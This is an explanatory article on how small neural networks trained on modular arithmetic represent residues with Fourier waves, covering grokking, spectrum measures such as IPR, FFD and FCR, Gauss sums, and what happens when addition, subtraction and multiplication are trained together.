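# How Training on Several Tasks or Several Moduli Changes the Fourier Representations of Modular Arithmetic Networks

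## What does a network learn from a single modular task, and how is it measured?

Modular arithmetic uses the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, called residues, where p is a fixed number called the modulus. Counting past p − 1 returns to 0, so the residues form a circle. Modular addition takes two residues a and b and gives the remainder of a + b after division by p, written (a + b) mod p. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, nine plus five is two. Subtraction, multiplication and polynomials such as a² + b² can also be computed mod p.

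Modular arithmetic tasks are a standard test case for research on neural networks because a small network can learn them completely, and researchers can then read much of its solution from its weights. A network trained on modular addition usually represents each residue a by the values of a few sine and cosine waves. A wave's frequency, k, is the whole number of cycles it completes over the p residues. Most of what researchers know about these waves comes from networks that learned one task with one modulus. A network that has to add and multiply, or to add with two different moduli, might use one set of waves for everything, learn a separate set for each task, or no longer rely on a small set. Telling these outcomes apart requires understanding the single-task network and the methods used to measure it.

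### The training set-up and grokking

The complete dataset for addition modulo p has only p² ordered pairs, each with one right answer. Researchers train the network on a fraction of the pairs and test it on the rest. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment that later work most often builds on. It used p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained on 30% of them. The network was a one-layer transformer, in which an attention step combines information from the input symbols and a block of neurons (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP) then processes the result. A learned table, the embedding, gave each number a vector of 128 entries, and the MLP had 512 neurons. The network was trained for 40,000 passes over the data with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so weights stay large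 only if they keep reducing the error.

Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100% while accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. Then, after around 10,000 passes, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had first reported this delayed jump, called grokking, in 2022. Nanda and colleagues saw it with all five random seeds they ran, and found that the change inside the network is more gradual. The network first memorises its training pairs (up to about pass 1,400 in the main run). A general mechanism then grows alongside the memorised answers for some 8,000 passes, with almost no visible effect on test accuracy. Test accuracy jumps only when weight decay removes the memorised part.

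Grokking depends on the details of the set-up. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, the same transformer never generalised within 40,000 passes, and with 60% or more it generalised without a delay. At p = 53 it failed until the experimenters raised the weight decay fivefold. Their transformers never grokked without regularisation (weight decay or a substitute for it), but Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, obtained grokking by plain gradient descent in a two-layer network with no regularisation. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, traced how weight decay affects the waves in their two-layer network. Several frequencies grow together in each neuron during memorisation. One then outgrows the others, and weight decay prunes the rest while test accuracy rises.

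### The trigonometric algorithm

The mechanism that Nanda and colleagues recovered turns addition into rotation. For a frequency k, the embedding sends the number a to a point on a circle, at an angle of 2πk/p per unit:

a → ( cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p) )

and it does the same for b. The network then needs the point that belongs to a + b, which it can build from products of the four values it already has:

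cos(2πk(a+b)/p) = cos(2πka/p) cos(2πkb/p) − sin(2πka/p) sin(2πkb/p)

sin(2πk(a+b)/p) = sin(2πka/p) cos(2πkb/p) + cos(2πka/p) sin(2πkb/p)

The attention step and the MLP supply these products. Finally the output weights give every candidate answer c a score, or logit. A third identity does the work:

cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p) = cos(2πk(a+b)/p) cos(2πkc/p) + sin(2πk(a+b)/p) sin(2πkc/p)

For a given c, the factors cos(2πkc/p) and sin(2πkc/p) are constants, so the network can store them as output weights and compute this last step as a weighted sum. The score of c is the sum of such cosines over the frequencies in use. Each cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. If the modulus is prime, each cosine is less than 1 for every other c.

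The main run used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of cosines at these frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits, and 433 of the 512 neurons were each well described by a single frequency. In a causal test called ablation, deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the error markedly, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. These five are the network's key frequencies, meaning that they carry most of the relevant weights and are necessary for correct answers. The other four seeds showed the same pattern, each with different frequencies.

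Researchers have disagreed over how the network gets from two points on a circle to a + b. Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that transformers with ordinary attention add the angles, as above (the "clock"), while transformers with uniform attention average the two points (the "pizza"). Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, argued that both are instances of one algorithm that needs about the same number of frequencies in either architecture. Their companion study, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025), found that first-layer neurons in both architectures form the same disc-shaped pattern, which Zhong and colleagues had linked only to the pizza.

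### Why one frequency is not enough

A single frequency already ranks the right answer first. The trouble is the margin. Take p = 13 with a = 5 and b = 11, so that the right answer is 3. The scores depend only on how far a candidate c lies from 3 around the circle, in either direction:

| Frequencies in use | Right answer | 1 away | 2 away | 3 away | 4 away | 5 away | 6 away | Lead over best rival |
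|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.35 | −0.75 | −0.97 | 0.11 |
| k = 5 | 1.00 | −0.75 | 0.12 | 0.57 | −0.97 | 0.89 | −0.35 | 0.11 |
| k = 1 and 5 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −1.33 | 0.14 | −1.33 | 1.31 |
| k = 1, 3 and 5 | 3.00 | 0.26 | −0.28 | 0.33 | −0.44 | 0.71 | −2.07 | 2.29 |
| all six | 6.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 6.50 |

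With k = 1, the neighbours of the right answer score almost as well as the answer itself. Using k = 5 instead does not increase the right answer's lead over its closest rivals, which are now five away. Adding the two waves increases the lead more than tenfold, because they peak together only at the right answer. At p = 113, a single wave of any frequency gives a lead of just 0.0015. The network could compensate with larger weights, but weight decay penalizes them.

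The last row is the extreme case. All ⌊p/2⌋ frequencies together (the brackets mean rounding down) cancel perfectly on the wrong answers. Far fewer will do, however. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that if m frequencies are drawn at random and

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

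then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every rival by more than δm. Since m is also the highest possible score, δ is the lead as a share of that maximum. Put in p = 113, an even chance of success and a lead of one tenth, and the formula asks for four frequencies. For a modulus ten times as large it asks for six. This is the sense in which the number of frequencies needed is O(log p), of the order of the logarithm of the modulus. The theorem shows that a small random set is enough. It does not show that training will find a small set.

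### Measuring a spectrum

The Fourier spectrum of a weight matrix lists how strongly each frequency is present in it. For the embedding, one treats each dimension as a function of the residue, decomposes that function into sines and cosines, and records the combined size of the coefficients across all dimensions for each frequency k. Frequencies k and p − k carry the same information, so a plot needs only ⌊p/2⌋ entries. A spectrum is sparse if a few entries dominate. Sparsity depends on the chosen waves, and a representation built from a few multiplicative characters, which are the waves suited to multiplication, can fill the whole ordinary spectrum.

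Gromov borrowed a measure from the physics of localisation, the inverse participation ratio (IPR). For one neuron, scale its Fourier coefficients w₁, …, w_D so that their squares add up to 1. Then

IPR = Σ |wᵢ|⁴

This quantity equals 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero and 1/D if all D coefficients are equally strong. Gromov averaged it over the neurons of a layer and found that the average rose sharply at the onset of grokking. Its value depends on how the transform lists frequencies. A pure wave has a value of 1 if the transform has one entry per frequency and 1/2 if it lists k and p − k separately, so values from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same transform.

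Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, introduced two further measures, and much of the work on joint training relies on them. Write μₖ for the vector of cosine coefficients at frequency k in a weight matrix, νₖ for the vector of sine coefficients, and ‖·‖ for the length of a vector. Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the share of components whose length exceeds a threshold η, relative to the longest of their type:

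FFD = 1/(2⌊p/2⌋) · Σₖ { 𝟙(‖μₖ‖ / maxᵢ ‖μᵢ‖ > η) + 𝟙(‖νₖ‖ / maxⱼ ‖νⱼ‖ > η) }

Here 𝟙 counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and Furuta and colleagues set η = 0.5. They used p = 97 throughout, which gives 48 frequencies and 96 components. A network with five key frequencies, each with a strong sine and a strong cosine, therefore has an FFD of 10/96, or about 0.10. The Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) measures the balance between the two types:

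FCR = 1/⌊p/2⌋ · Σₖ min( ‖μₖ‖/‖νₖ‖, ‖νₖ‖/‖μₖ‖ )

FCR is 1 if sine and cosine are equally strong at every frequency and falls towards 0 if one of them dominates. In the embeddings of single-task networks, averaged over three seeds, FFD fell during grokking on addition while FCR stayed high. On multiplication, FFD stayed at 1.0 while FCR fell.

Both measures have properties that matter when a second task is added. FFD counts components relative to the strongest one, so it can fall when a single frequency grows, even if no other frequency is lost. It can also miss a weak frequency that the network needs. For example, a network that uses ten frequencies, one of them more than twice as strong as each of the others, has an FFD of 2/96, lower than that of the five-frequency network above. FCR averages over all 48 frequencies, including those the network does not use, where the ratio compares two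 small noise values. When recomputing the measures, it also matters that the printed formulas for μₖ and νₖ sum only over residues from 1 to ⌊p/2⌋, whereas a full transform sums over all p.

IPR and FFD can also give opposite results on the same network. In the two-layer network of He and colleagues, trained with p = 23, each of the 512 neurons settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. Each neuron's spectrum is therefore as sparse as possible, while the matrix as a whole is not sparse at all. A claim that joint training makes representations "denser" has to specify whether it refers to individual neurons or the whole matrix.

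### How many frequencies a single task produces

McCracken and colleagues put the number of frequencies in the transformers of Nanda and colleagues at three to eight. The original counts by setting spread slightly wider:

| Network | Modulus | Runs | Key frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, 30% of pairs | 113 | 5 | 3–5 |
| One-layer transformer, 40–90% of pairs | 113 | 6 | 2–5 |
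| Two-layer transformer | 113 | 5 | 3–5 |
| One-layer transformer, stronger weight decay | 53 | 5 | 3–4 |
| One-layer transformer | 109 | 5 | 4–5 |
| One-layer transformer, dropout 0.5 in place of weight decay | 113 | 3 | 5–7 |
| One-layer transformer, dropout 0.2 in place of weight decay | 113 | 3 | 8–9 |

Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step. Replacing weight decay with dropout on the same task roughly doubled the number of frequencies, and the embedding was no longer sparse. Nanda and colleagues suspected that networks trained with dropout need redundancy, and that these networks had perhaps not trained long enough.

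Some networks use every available frequency. Gromov wrote down explicit weights for a two-layer network that solves modular addition this way. The waves reinforce one another at the right answer, and random phases cancel the unwanted terms as the layer gets wider. He and colleagues later found the complete set of frequencies in trained networks. They explained that, for a fixed number of neurons, an even spread over all frequencies and phases gives the right answer the largest lead. In their analysis, the summed waves still leave two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, each half the height of the true one.

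The same task can yield four frequencies or all of them, apparently depending on the architecture. McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs on moduli from 59 to 66 and found about ⌊p/2⌋ frequencies only in networks with one hidden layer and fixed one-hot inputs (each number activates its own input unit). Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the count to a handful. Over a wide range of prime and composite moduli, the counts in transformers and in MLPs with few frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve, as the paper's theorem suggests. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why the number of frequencies drops, which is puzzling because their theory and the ablations of He and colleagues both indicate that more frequencies give a better margin.

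To interpret the number of frequencies in a network trained on two tasks, one must also train the same architecture on each task alone, with the same width, regularisation and fraction of the data. Across five runs that differed only in seed, the number of frequencies ranged from three to five, so a difference of one or two between a single joint run and a single control is within ordinary variation. Frequencies must also be counted at the same place in each network, because the count can differ between layers. In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, the embedding contained six noticeable frequencies, of which later layers used five.

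### Three ways of combining tasks

Joint training here means training a network on several tasks in the same run. This can be done with at least three designs, which differ in how much the tasks have to share.

In the first design, an extra input symbol, the operator token, names the operation. The transformers of Furuta and colleagues read three symbols, a, the operator and b, and their vocabulary consists of 97 numbers plus one token for each operation. With several moduli, a token can similarly name the modulus. All tasks must share the number embeddings and the output weights, so the number 5 has the same embedding vector whether the network adds or multiplies it. Between the embedding and the output, tasks can use different neurons, because the operator token can change which neurons are active. Since the embedding has only one spectrum for all tasks, finding out which task uses a given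 frequency requires deleting that frequency and testing each task separately.

Separate task heads divide the tasks at the output. The tasks share a body, but each has its own final layer, or head, which turns the body's activations into answers. If the input does not name the task, the body produces the same activations for a given pair (a, b) regardless of the head, so it must always compute everything that any head needs. This requires more of the hidden layers than an operator token does. The output weights can differ between tasks, so each head has its own spectrum, and comparing these spectra shows directly which frequencies two tasks both use.

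Randomly mixed labels remove even that division, so no weight belongs to either task. The network receives only a and b, and the target is sometimes the answer to one task and sometimes the answer to the other. If the label is drawn afresh each time with equal odds, the network minimises its error by giving each answer a probability of one half, so a single set of logits must have two peaks. For addition and subtraction with an odd modulus, the two answers coincide only when b = 0, which caps accuracy on the drawn label just above 50%. If the experimenter instead draws each label once and keeps it, the network can memorise the draws, and part of its spectrum may reflect this noise rather than either task.

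## Which frequencies can two operations share in theory?

The algorithm for modular addition places the residues on circles, one for each frequency, and adds angles. Two operations can share a frequency if both can work on the same circle. With a prime modulus, addition and subtraction can share every frequency, but addition and multiplication can share very little unless the network keeps nearly every frequency. The label "own derivation" below marks steps that don't come from the cited works.

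### Addition and subtraction

Subtracting b turns the second angle backwards:

cos(2πk(a−b)/p) = cos(2πka/p) cos(2πkb/p) + sin(2πka/p) sin(2πkb/p)

sin(2πk(a−b)/p) = sin(2πka/p) cos(2πkb/p) − cos(2πka/p) sin(2πkb/p)

These are the identities for addition with the sign of sin(2πkb/p) reversed. The embedding supplies the same four values, and the hidden layer forms the same four products but combines them with different signs. The output weights stay the same because they only compare the resulting angle with the angle of each candidate c.

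*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (Doshi, He and colleagues, 2024) gives explicit weights for a two-layer network that computes any combination c₁a + c₂b mod p. A hidden neuron with frequency k at the output has frequency c₁k for a and c₂k for b. For subtraction, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −1, so the neuron's frequency for b is −k, and a wave at −k is the wave at k run in reverse.

The same frequencies also give addition and subtraction the same margin between the right answer and the wrong ones (own derivation), because a candidate's score depends in the same way on its distance from the right answer in both tasks. Any set of frequencies that is good enough for addition therefore also works for subtraction.

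None of this forces a network to share frequencies between operations. Each frequency takes up two dimensions of the embedding, so five shared frequencies need ten dimensions and two separate sets of five need twenty. A 128-dimensional embedding has room for either. The algebra also doesn't determine which frequencies a network learns. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) found that these vary with the random seed.

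Some overlap will therefore occur by chance. If a network with p = 97 used five of the 48 frequencies for addition and five for subtraction, each set chosen independently at random, the two sets would share 0.52 frequencies on average. About 44% of such networks would have at least one shared frequency (own derivation), so a single shared frequency is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Multiplication as addition of exponents

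Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition after a change of labels. Every prime p has at least one generator g, a residue whose powers run through all the non-zero residues. For p = 5, g = 2 works, since its powers are 1, 2, 4 and 3 before returning to 1. The exponent that produces a residue a is its discrete logarithm, log_g(a). Multiplying 3 by 4 means adding their exponents, 3 and 2, to get 5. Exponents wrap around at p − 1 = 4, so 5 becomes 1, and 2¹ = 2 is equal to 12 mod 5.

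The residues look scrambled when ordered by exponent. But a learned embedding can give each residue any vector, so a network can arrange the residues around a circle by exponent as easily as by size.

The waves that suit an operation are its characters. A character is a function that turns the operation into multiplication of complex numbers of length 1. For addition the characters are

ψₖ(a) = e^(2πika/p), so that ψₖ(a + b) = ψₖ(a) ψₖ(b)

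and their real and imaginary parts are the familiar cosine and sine. For multiplication they are

χⱼ(a) = e^(2πij·log_g(a)/(p−1)), so that χⱼ(ab) = χⱼ(a) χⱼ(b)

for j from 0 to p − 2 (the i in both exponents is the square root of −1). The character with j = 0 equals 1 everywhere and is called trivial. The numbers j and k label different kinds of wave, so "frequency 14" in one spectrum has nothing to do with "frequency 14" in the other. As Nica (2023), in *Gauss Sums*, points out, multiplication also has no canonical generator. Choosing another g relabels the multiplicative frequencies, so the values of j are comparable only between analyses that use the same one.

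Chughtai and colleagues described an algorithm that covers both cases because it works for any finite group. A group is a set with an operation that can always be undone. The network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for a and b, and scores each candidate c by how close the product is to the matrix for c. For addition mod p, the matrices are rotations, and the algorithm reduces to the one that Nanda and colleagues found. The non-zero residues form a group under multiplication, with p − 1 elements in one cycle, so the same algorithm applies with exponents in place of residues.

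Trained networks do learn this solution. Doshi and colleagues trained a two-layer network on multiplication mod 97, reordered its weights by discrete logarithm, and found that the neurons had become periodic as the network grokked.

### How much of a multiplicative wave can additive waves supply?

A network could still reuse addition's frequencies for multiplication if a few additive waves together came close to a multiplicative character. A classical calculation rules this out. The strength of a character χ at additive frequency k is the size of

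χ̂(k) = Σₐ χ(a) e^(2πika/p)

where a runs over the non-zero residues. Nica evaluates this size in three steps:

1. For k ≠ 0, substitute b = ka. As a runs over the non-zero residues, so does b, and χ(a) = χ(b)/χ(k). Hence χ̂(k) = G/χ(k), where G = χ̂(1) is the Gauss sum of χ. Since χ(k) has length 1, the character is equally strong at every non-zero frequency.
2. For k = 0, the expression is the sum of all values of χ, which is 0 for every non-trivial character.
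3. The squared strengths over all p frequencies add up to p times the sum of |χ(a)|², which is p(p − 1). The p − 1 non-zero frequencies contribute equally, so |G|² = p.

Every non-trivial multiplicative character therefore has a Fourier coefficient of magnitude √p at every non-zero additive frequency. Conrad, in *Gauss and Jacobi Sums on Finite Fields and Z/mZ*, gets the same magnitude by multiplying G by its complex conjugate.

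For p = 5, the calculation fits in a small table. The character with j = 2 is +1 on the squares, 1 and 4, and −1 on 2 and 3:

| | a = 1 | a = 2 | a = 3 | a = 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Character × cosine, k = 1 | 0.309 | 0.809 | 0.809 | 0.309 | 2.236 |
| Character × sine, k = 1 | 0.951 | −0.588 | 0.588 | −0.951 | 0 |
| Character × cosine, k = 2 | −0.809 | −0.309 | −0.309 | −0.809 | −2.236 |
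| Character × sine, k = 2 | 0.588 | 0.951 | −0.951 | −0.588 | 0 |

The sines cancel because a and 5 − a have the same character value and opposite sines. This leaves a weighted sum of cosines of size √5 ≈ 2.236. Modulo 7, the squares are 1, 2 and 4, so the character values are 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1. Here a and 7 − a have opposite values, so the cosines cancel and the weighted sines add up to 2(0.782 + 0.975 − 0.434) = 2.646, which is √7. For this character, which separates squares from non-squares, the sum is real if p has remainder 1 when divided by 4 and imaginary if the remainder is 3.

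Whether the other characters consist of cosines or sines depends on whether j is even or odd (own derivation). Since −1 equals g to the power (p − 1)/2, χⱼ(−1) = (−1)ʲ. A character with even j therefore takes the same value at a and −a and consists of cosines only, while one with odd j changes sign and consists of sines only. Modulo 5, for instance, the character with j = 1 takes the values 1, i, −i and −1, and contains no cosines.

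The equal spread limits how much two tasks can share. A set of m additive frequencies captures a fraction 2m/(p − 1) of a multiplicative character's energy, or total squared strength (own derivation). At p = 97, five frequencies capture about 10%, and capturing 90% takes 44 of the 48. An embedding that keeps all 48 contains every multiplicative character and needs only 96 dimensions, so a dense embedding can serve both tasks. The limit applies only to waves that the embedding contains directly. A single additive frequency already gives each residue its own point on the circle, and a deep enough network could compute multiplicative waves from those points in its later layers.

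### What the two bases show

A network can be sparse in the multiplicative basis and look dense in the additive one. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, measured this in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, trained on 30% of the products of non-zero residues mod 113:

| Measure | Additive basis | Multiplicative basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding spectrum (0 = even, 1 = concentrated) | 0.071 | 0.579 |
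| Effective number of frequencies | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Key frequencies | none | j = 2, 8, 47, 56 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

Nguyen concludes that earlier work on multiplication found dense spectra because it used the wrong basis. This closely fits the Gauss-sum result, although Nguyen's additive waves had a period of 112 rather than 113, so the spectra would not be expected to be exactly flat. The detailed measurements come from one network. Nguyen also reports four to seven key frequencies for each of ten primes between 59 and 113, and the same mechanism in about 80% of seeds at p = 113, but does not give the number of seeds or describe the other 20%. Nguyen writes that Doshi and colleagues had also used the ordinary transform, but this is incorrect, because their 2024 paper first reorders the weights by discrete logarithm.

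An additive wave is just as evenly spread over the non-trivial multiplicative characters, so the mismatch holds in both directions. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) tests both operations for p = 97. Relabelling by discrete logarithm made the signal for multiplication up to 5.9 times as concentrated, but reduced the concentration of the signal for addition to 0.2 to 0.3 times its value in the additive basis.

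If a network both adds and multiplies, researchers therefore have to measure it in both bases, and a low FFD is not enough to show that the tasks share frequencies (own derivation). Suppose that at p = 97 the embedding holds a few additive waves and, in separate dimensions, four equally strong multiplicative characters, two even and two odd. In the additive basis, the characters form a level floor at about 28% of the height of addition's peaks. This is below FFD's threshold of one half, so FFD would be low, indicating a sparse spectrum, even though multiplication uses no particular additive frequency. The floor would exceed the threshold only if the multiplicative characters were about twice as strong as the additive waves.

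### Can multiplication rely on cosines alone?

According to Nguyen, Furuta and colleagues found that networks trained on multiplication favour cosines at all frequencies. A network that has grokked multiplication must still have some sine components. The cosines of a and −a are equal at every frequency, so an embedding made only of cosines gives both residues the same vector. The network then gives the same answer for ab and −ab, so it gets at most half of the products of non-zero residues right.

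Unequal numbers of even and odd multiplicative characters can explain a partial bias (own derivation). In an embedding built from equally strong characters, each even one adds the same amount to the squared length of every cosine component, and each odd one does the same for every sine component. If both kinds are present, FFD is exactly 1, because all components of a type are equally long. FCR is the square root of the ratio of the smaller group's size to the larger's. Of Nguyen's four key frequencies, 2, 8 and 56 are even and only 47 is odd. At equal strength they would give an FCR of √(1/3), about 0.58, with cosines dominant. Furuta and colleagues measured this pattern for multiplication alone.

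However, the theory gives no reason for cosines to dominate consistently. At p = 97, there are 24 even and 24 odd frequencies available. Even an embedding made only of sines could work, since it gives a and −a opposite vectors.

Details of the measurement can also affect the measured balance between cosines and sines. At a = 0 every cosine is 1 and every sine is 0, so an unusual embedding vector for zero adds to the cosines at all frequencies and never to the sines. The effect is small unless that vector is long. With four characters at p = 97, it would have to be about five times as long as the others to count as much as one character. A sum over only half of the residues, as in the printed formulas of Furuta and colleagues, cannot separate even characters from odd ones because it includes only one of each pair a and −a.

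### Zero and composite moduli

Zero has no discrete logarithm, because no power of g is 0, and by convention every non-trivial character is set to 0 there. If a or b is zero, all the products in the hidden layer then vanish and every candidate answer gets the same score, so the network needs an extra feature to recognise zero. The explicit solution of Doshi and colleagues gives zero its own hidden neuron, and Nguyen left zero out of the data. Zero appears in only 193 of the 9,409 input pairs for p = 97, but it matters in joint training because addition treats it as an ordinary point on the circle, while in multiplication it makes the answer zero whatever the other input is.

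Composite moduli have many such exceptions. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so multiplication by 3 cannot be undone. Residues like 3 are called zero divisors, and they prevent the full multiplication table from being a group. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, proposed that transformers handle the table by dividing the residues into classes according to their greatest common divisor with the modulus n. If n is square-free, meaning that no prime divides it twice, each class is a group with its own identity element. For example, the residues 3, 6, 9 and 12 form a class modulo 15. Its identity is 6, since 6 × 3 = 18 ≡ 3, and 3 and 12 are inverses, since 3 × 12 = 36 ≡ 6. In their account, the network first determines which class the product belongs to, then scores the candidates in that class using the characters of its group.

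The main test was a one-layer transformer trained on multiplication mod 165, where the residues fall into eight classes. Some of these classes form groups that are not a single cycle. For example, the group of 80 invertible residues combines cycles of length 2, 4 and 10. This is no obstacle in principle. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) explains that in any finite group where the order of the operands does not matter, the operation reduces to modular addition in each component. In the class of invertible residues, 8 of 79 frequencies held 97.0% of the embedding's spectral energy. In the class of residues that share only the factor 3 with 165, 7 of 39 held 96.8%. One attention head followed the class boundaries, while the other three varied within classes. The share of logit variance explained by the predicted characters ranged from 71.2%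 for invertible products to 99.4% for a class of two residues.

Chen and colleagues also saw classes reuse each other's frequencies along the cycles they have in common, which would be a form of sharing within a single task. Their main example is one neuron in one network. They describe all their evidence as correlational because they did not delete anything to see whether performance fell. Their account covers only square-free moduli. Modulo 4, for example, 2 × 2 = 0, so the class that contains only 2 has no identity element.

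The Gauss-sum barrier is also weaker for composite moduli, where a multiplicative character can use a smaller share of the frequencies. Conrad shows that if a character modulo m does not come from a smaller modulus, its Fourier transform has magnitude √m at frequencies that share no factor with m and 0 at the rest. Modulo 15, such a character uses 8 of the 14 non-zero frequencies.

Characters that come from a small prime factor are sparser still (own derivation). One example is the function that equals 1, −1 or 0 when a leaves remainder 1, 2 or 0 on division by 3. It preserves multiplication and, when the modulus is 165, is a multiple of a single additive sine wave at frequency 55. The characters for the factor 5 need two additive frequencies, and those for 11 need five. These eight frequencies, out of 82, determine a residue's remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11, and hence the residue itself,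 which is enough for both addition and multiplication. A network could therefore share one sparse set between the two operations at n = 165, which is impossible at a prime of similar size. Chen and colleagues trained only on multiplication, so their results do not show whether a joint network would use this overlap.

### Predictions for joint training

The table gives the predictions for a large prime modulus. I derived these, except for the identities and the Gauss sum. The predictions describe solutions available to a network with a learned embedding, but training may produce others.

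| | Addition with subtraction | Addition with multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Can a small set of waves serve both tasks? | Yes: any set that works for one works equally well for the other | No: at p = 97, five additive frequencies hold about 10% of a multiplicative character |
| Additive spectrum of the embedding | A few peaks, as in a single-task network, or up to twice as many if the tasks do not share | Addition's peaks above a flat floor |
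| Multiplicative spectrum of the embedding | Flat | Multiplication's peaks above a flat floor |
| Sines and cosines in the additive basis | Both, about equally strong at each key frequency | Balanced at addition's peaks; in the floor, the balance depends on how many even and odd characters the network uses |
| Effect of deleting one of addition's key frequencies | Harms both tasks if they share it | Harms addition, but removes only about 2% of each multiplicative character at p = 97 |

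## Do addition, subtraction and multiplication share frequencies when trained together?

Modulo a prime, addition and subtraction can use the same few waves, while multiplication needs different ones. Only a few experiments have tested whether networks trained on several operations at once follow this pattern. Their results support it for multiplication but partly conflict on addition and subtraction.

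### Each operation on its own

In the most complete comparison, Furuta and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers (p = 97, three seeds) on each operation separately and then on all three together, for up to 300,000 steps. The transformers grokked each operation when trained on it alone with 30% of the pairs.

The embedding for subtraction was sparse, like the one for addition. Multiplication's embedding and neuron-logit map both contained every frequency, with cosines stronger than sines. The neuron-logit map is the matrix that converts hidden neuron activations into scores for the candidate answers.

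Subtraction differed from addition in this later part of the network, where its neuron-logit map favoured cosines. Furuta and colleagues then divided each network's logits into the key frequencies, the other frequencies and a remainder, and measured the loss with some of these parts removed. Guessing gives a loss of about 4.6.

| Parts of the logits kept | Loss on addition | Loss on subtraction |
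|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies only | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Key and other frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies and remainder | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Other frequencies and remainder | 5.4 | 21.9 |

The key frequencies are enough for addition, but for subtraction they leave a loss of 0.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one half for the right answer. Furuta and colleagues conclude that subtraction uses information from all frequencies as well as from the remainder. It seems to rely mainly on the remainder, since in their results restoring the remainder brings the loss almost to zero, while restoring the other frequencies hardly reduces it.

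The architecture may explain this remainder (own derivation). The transformer of Furuta and colleagues had no positional embeddings, which normally encode each symbol's position in the input, so it could distinguish a from b only because b came last. This limitation matters for subtraction, because a − b and b − a are different answers, but not for addition or multiplication.

Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, analysed 20 transformers that had learned subtraction at p = 113. Because the input ended with an equals sign, the networks needed positional information to learn subtraction. The researchers removed everything from the hidden activations except the average and five frequencies, and accuracy stayed at 100%. This suggests that a few frequencies are enough for subtraction too, although accuracy is a less sensitive measure than loss.

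Furuta and colleagues also tested how much one operation can reuse of another's solution. They froze the embedding of a trained network and trained the remaining weights on a different operation. Embeddings from addition made subtraction grok faster, and vice versa. Embeddings from multiplication hindered addition and subtraction, and embeddings from those two hindered multiplication, in some cases even with 90% of the pairs in the training set. Yet all three operations grokked with a frozen random embedding.

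The theory explains why random vectors serve multiplication better than vectors trained on addition (own derivation). In 128 dimensions, 97 random vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so the later layers can read any wave from them. A sparse embedding trained on addition contains only a few waves, and these have little overlap with any multiplicative character.

In another test, only the embedding and output weights were trained, while the rest of the network (the body) stayed frozen. A body previously trained on addition sped up learning multiplication, and vice versa. This makes sense because the body only combines sines and cosines, while the embedding determines the angle of each residue. Bodies trained on subtraction transferred badly, even to subtraction itself, so a failed transfer involving subtraction is weak evidence that two operations need different algorithms.

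A network needs some sines to multiply correctly, so the cosine bias for multiplication can only be partial. This bias probably doesn't come from the half-range sum in the paper's formulas for FFD and FCR, because the example code in its appendix computes the spectra over all residues.

Furuta and colleagues saw broadly the same trends at p = 59 and p = 113. But the bias toward cosines may not be systematic, because if each network's preference for even or odd characters were random, cosines would dominate at all three moduli about one time in eight.

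### All three operations in one network

When Furuta and colleagues mixed the three operations in the training data, the network could grok all of them in the same run, which they call co-grokking, but 30% of the data was no longer enough for this. Test accuracy also rose more slowly on multiplication than on the other two operations. Furuta and colleagues suggest that the different Fourier representations interfere with each other.

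Multiplication is a more likely cause of the difficulty than the number of tasks. Riemenschneider and Frank trained addition and subtraction together on 30% of the pairs, and only 1 of 21 runs failed. In an informal replication of Nanda and colleagues' experiment, extended to addition and subtraction, all three runs grokked at p = 79. At that modulus, 30% of the pairs is about 1,900 per operation, compared with 2,800 at p = 97, so a shortage of examples does not explain the difficulty either. However, the architectures also differ, and nobody has trained all pairs of operations in the same set-up.

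Learning addition first appears to make multiplication harder. In *Biregular Sparse Initialization Shifts the Rate and Shape of Compositional Escape*, Castellon and Biswas trained a two-layer transformer on addition and then introduced multiplication. Validation accuracy typically stalled near 43%. When they started from networks with only 2.3% of the usual connections, arranged according to Ramanujan graphs (sparse, very well-connected regular graphs), 11 of 15 runs escaped the plateau. The plateau is consistent with the frozen-embedding results, in which the waves for addition were a poor starting point for multiplication.

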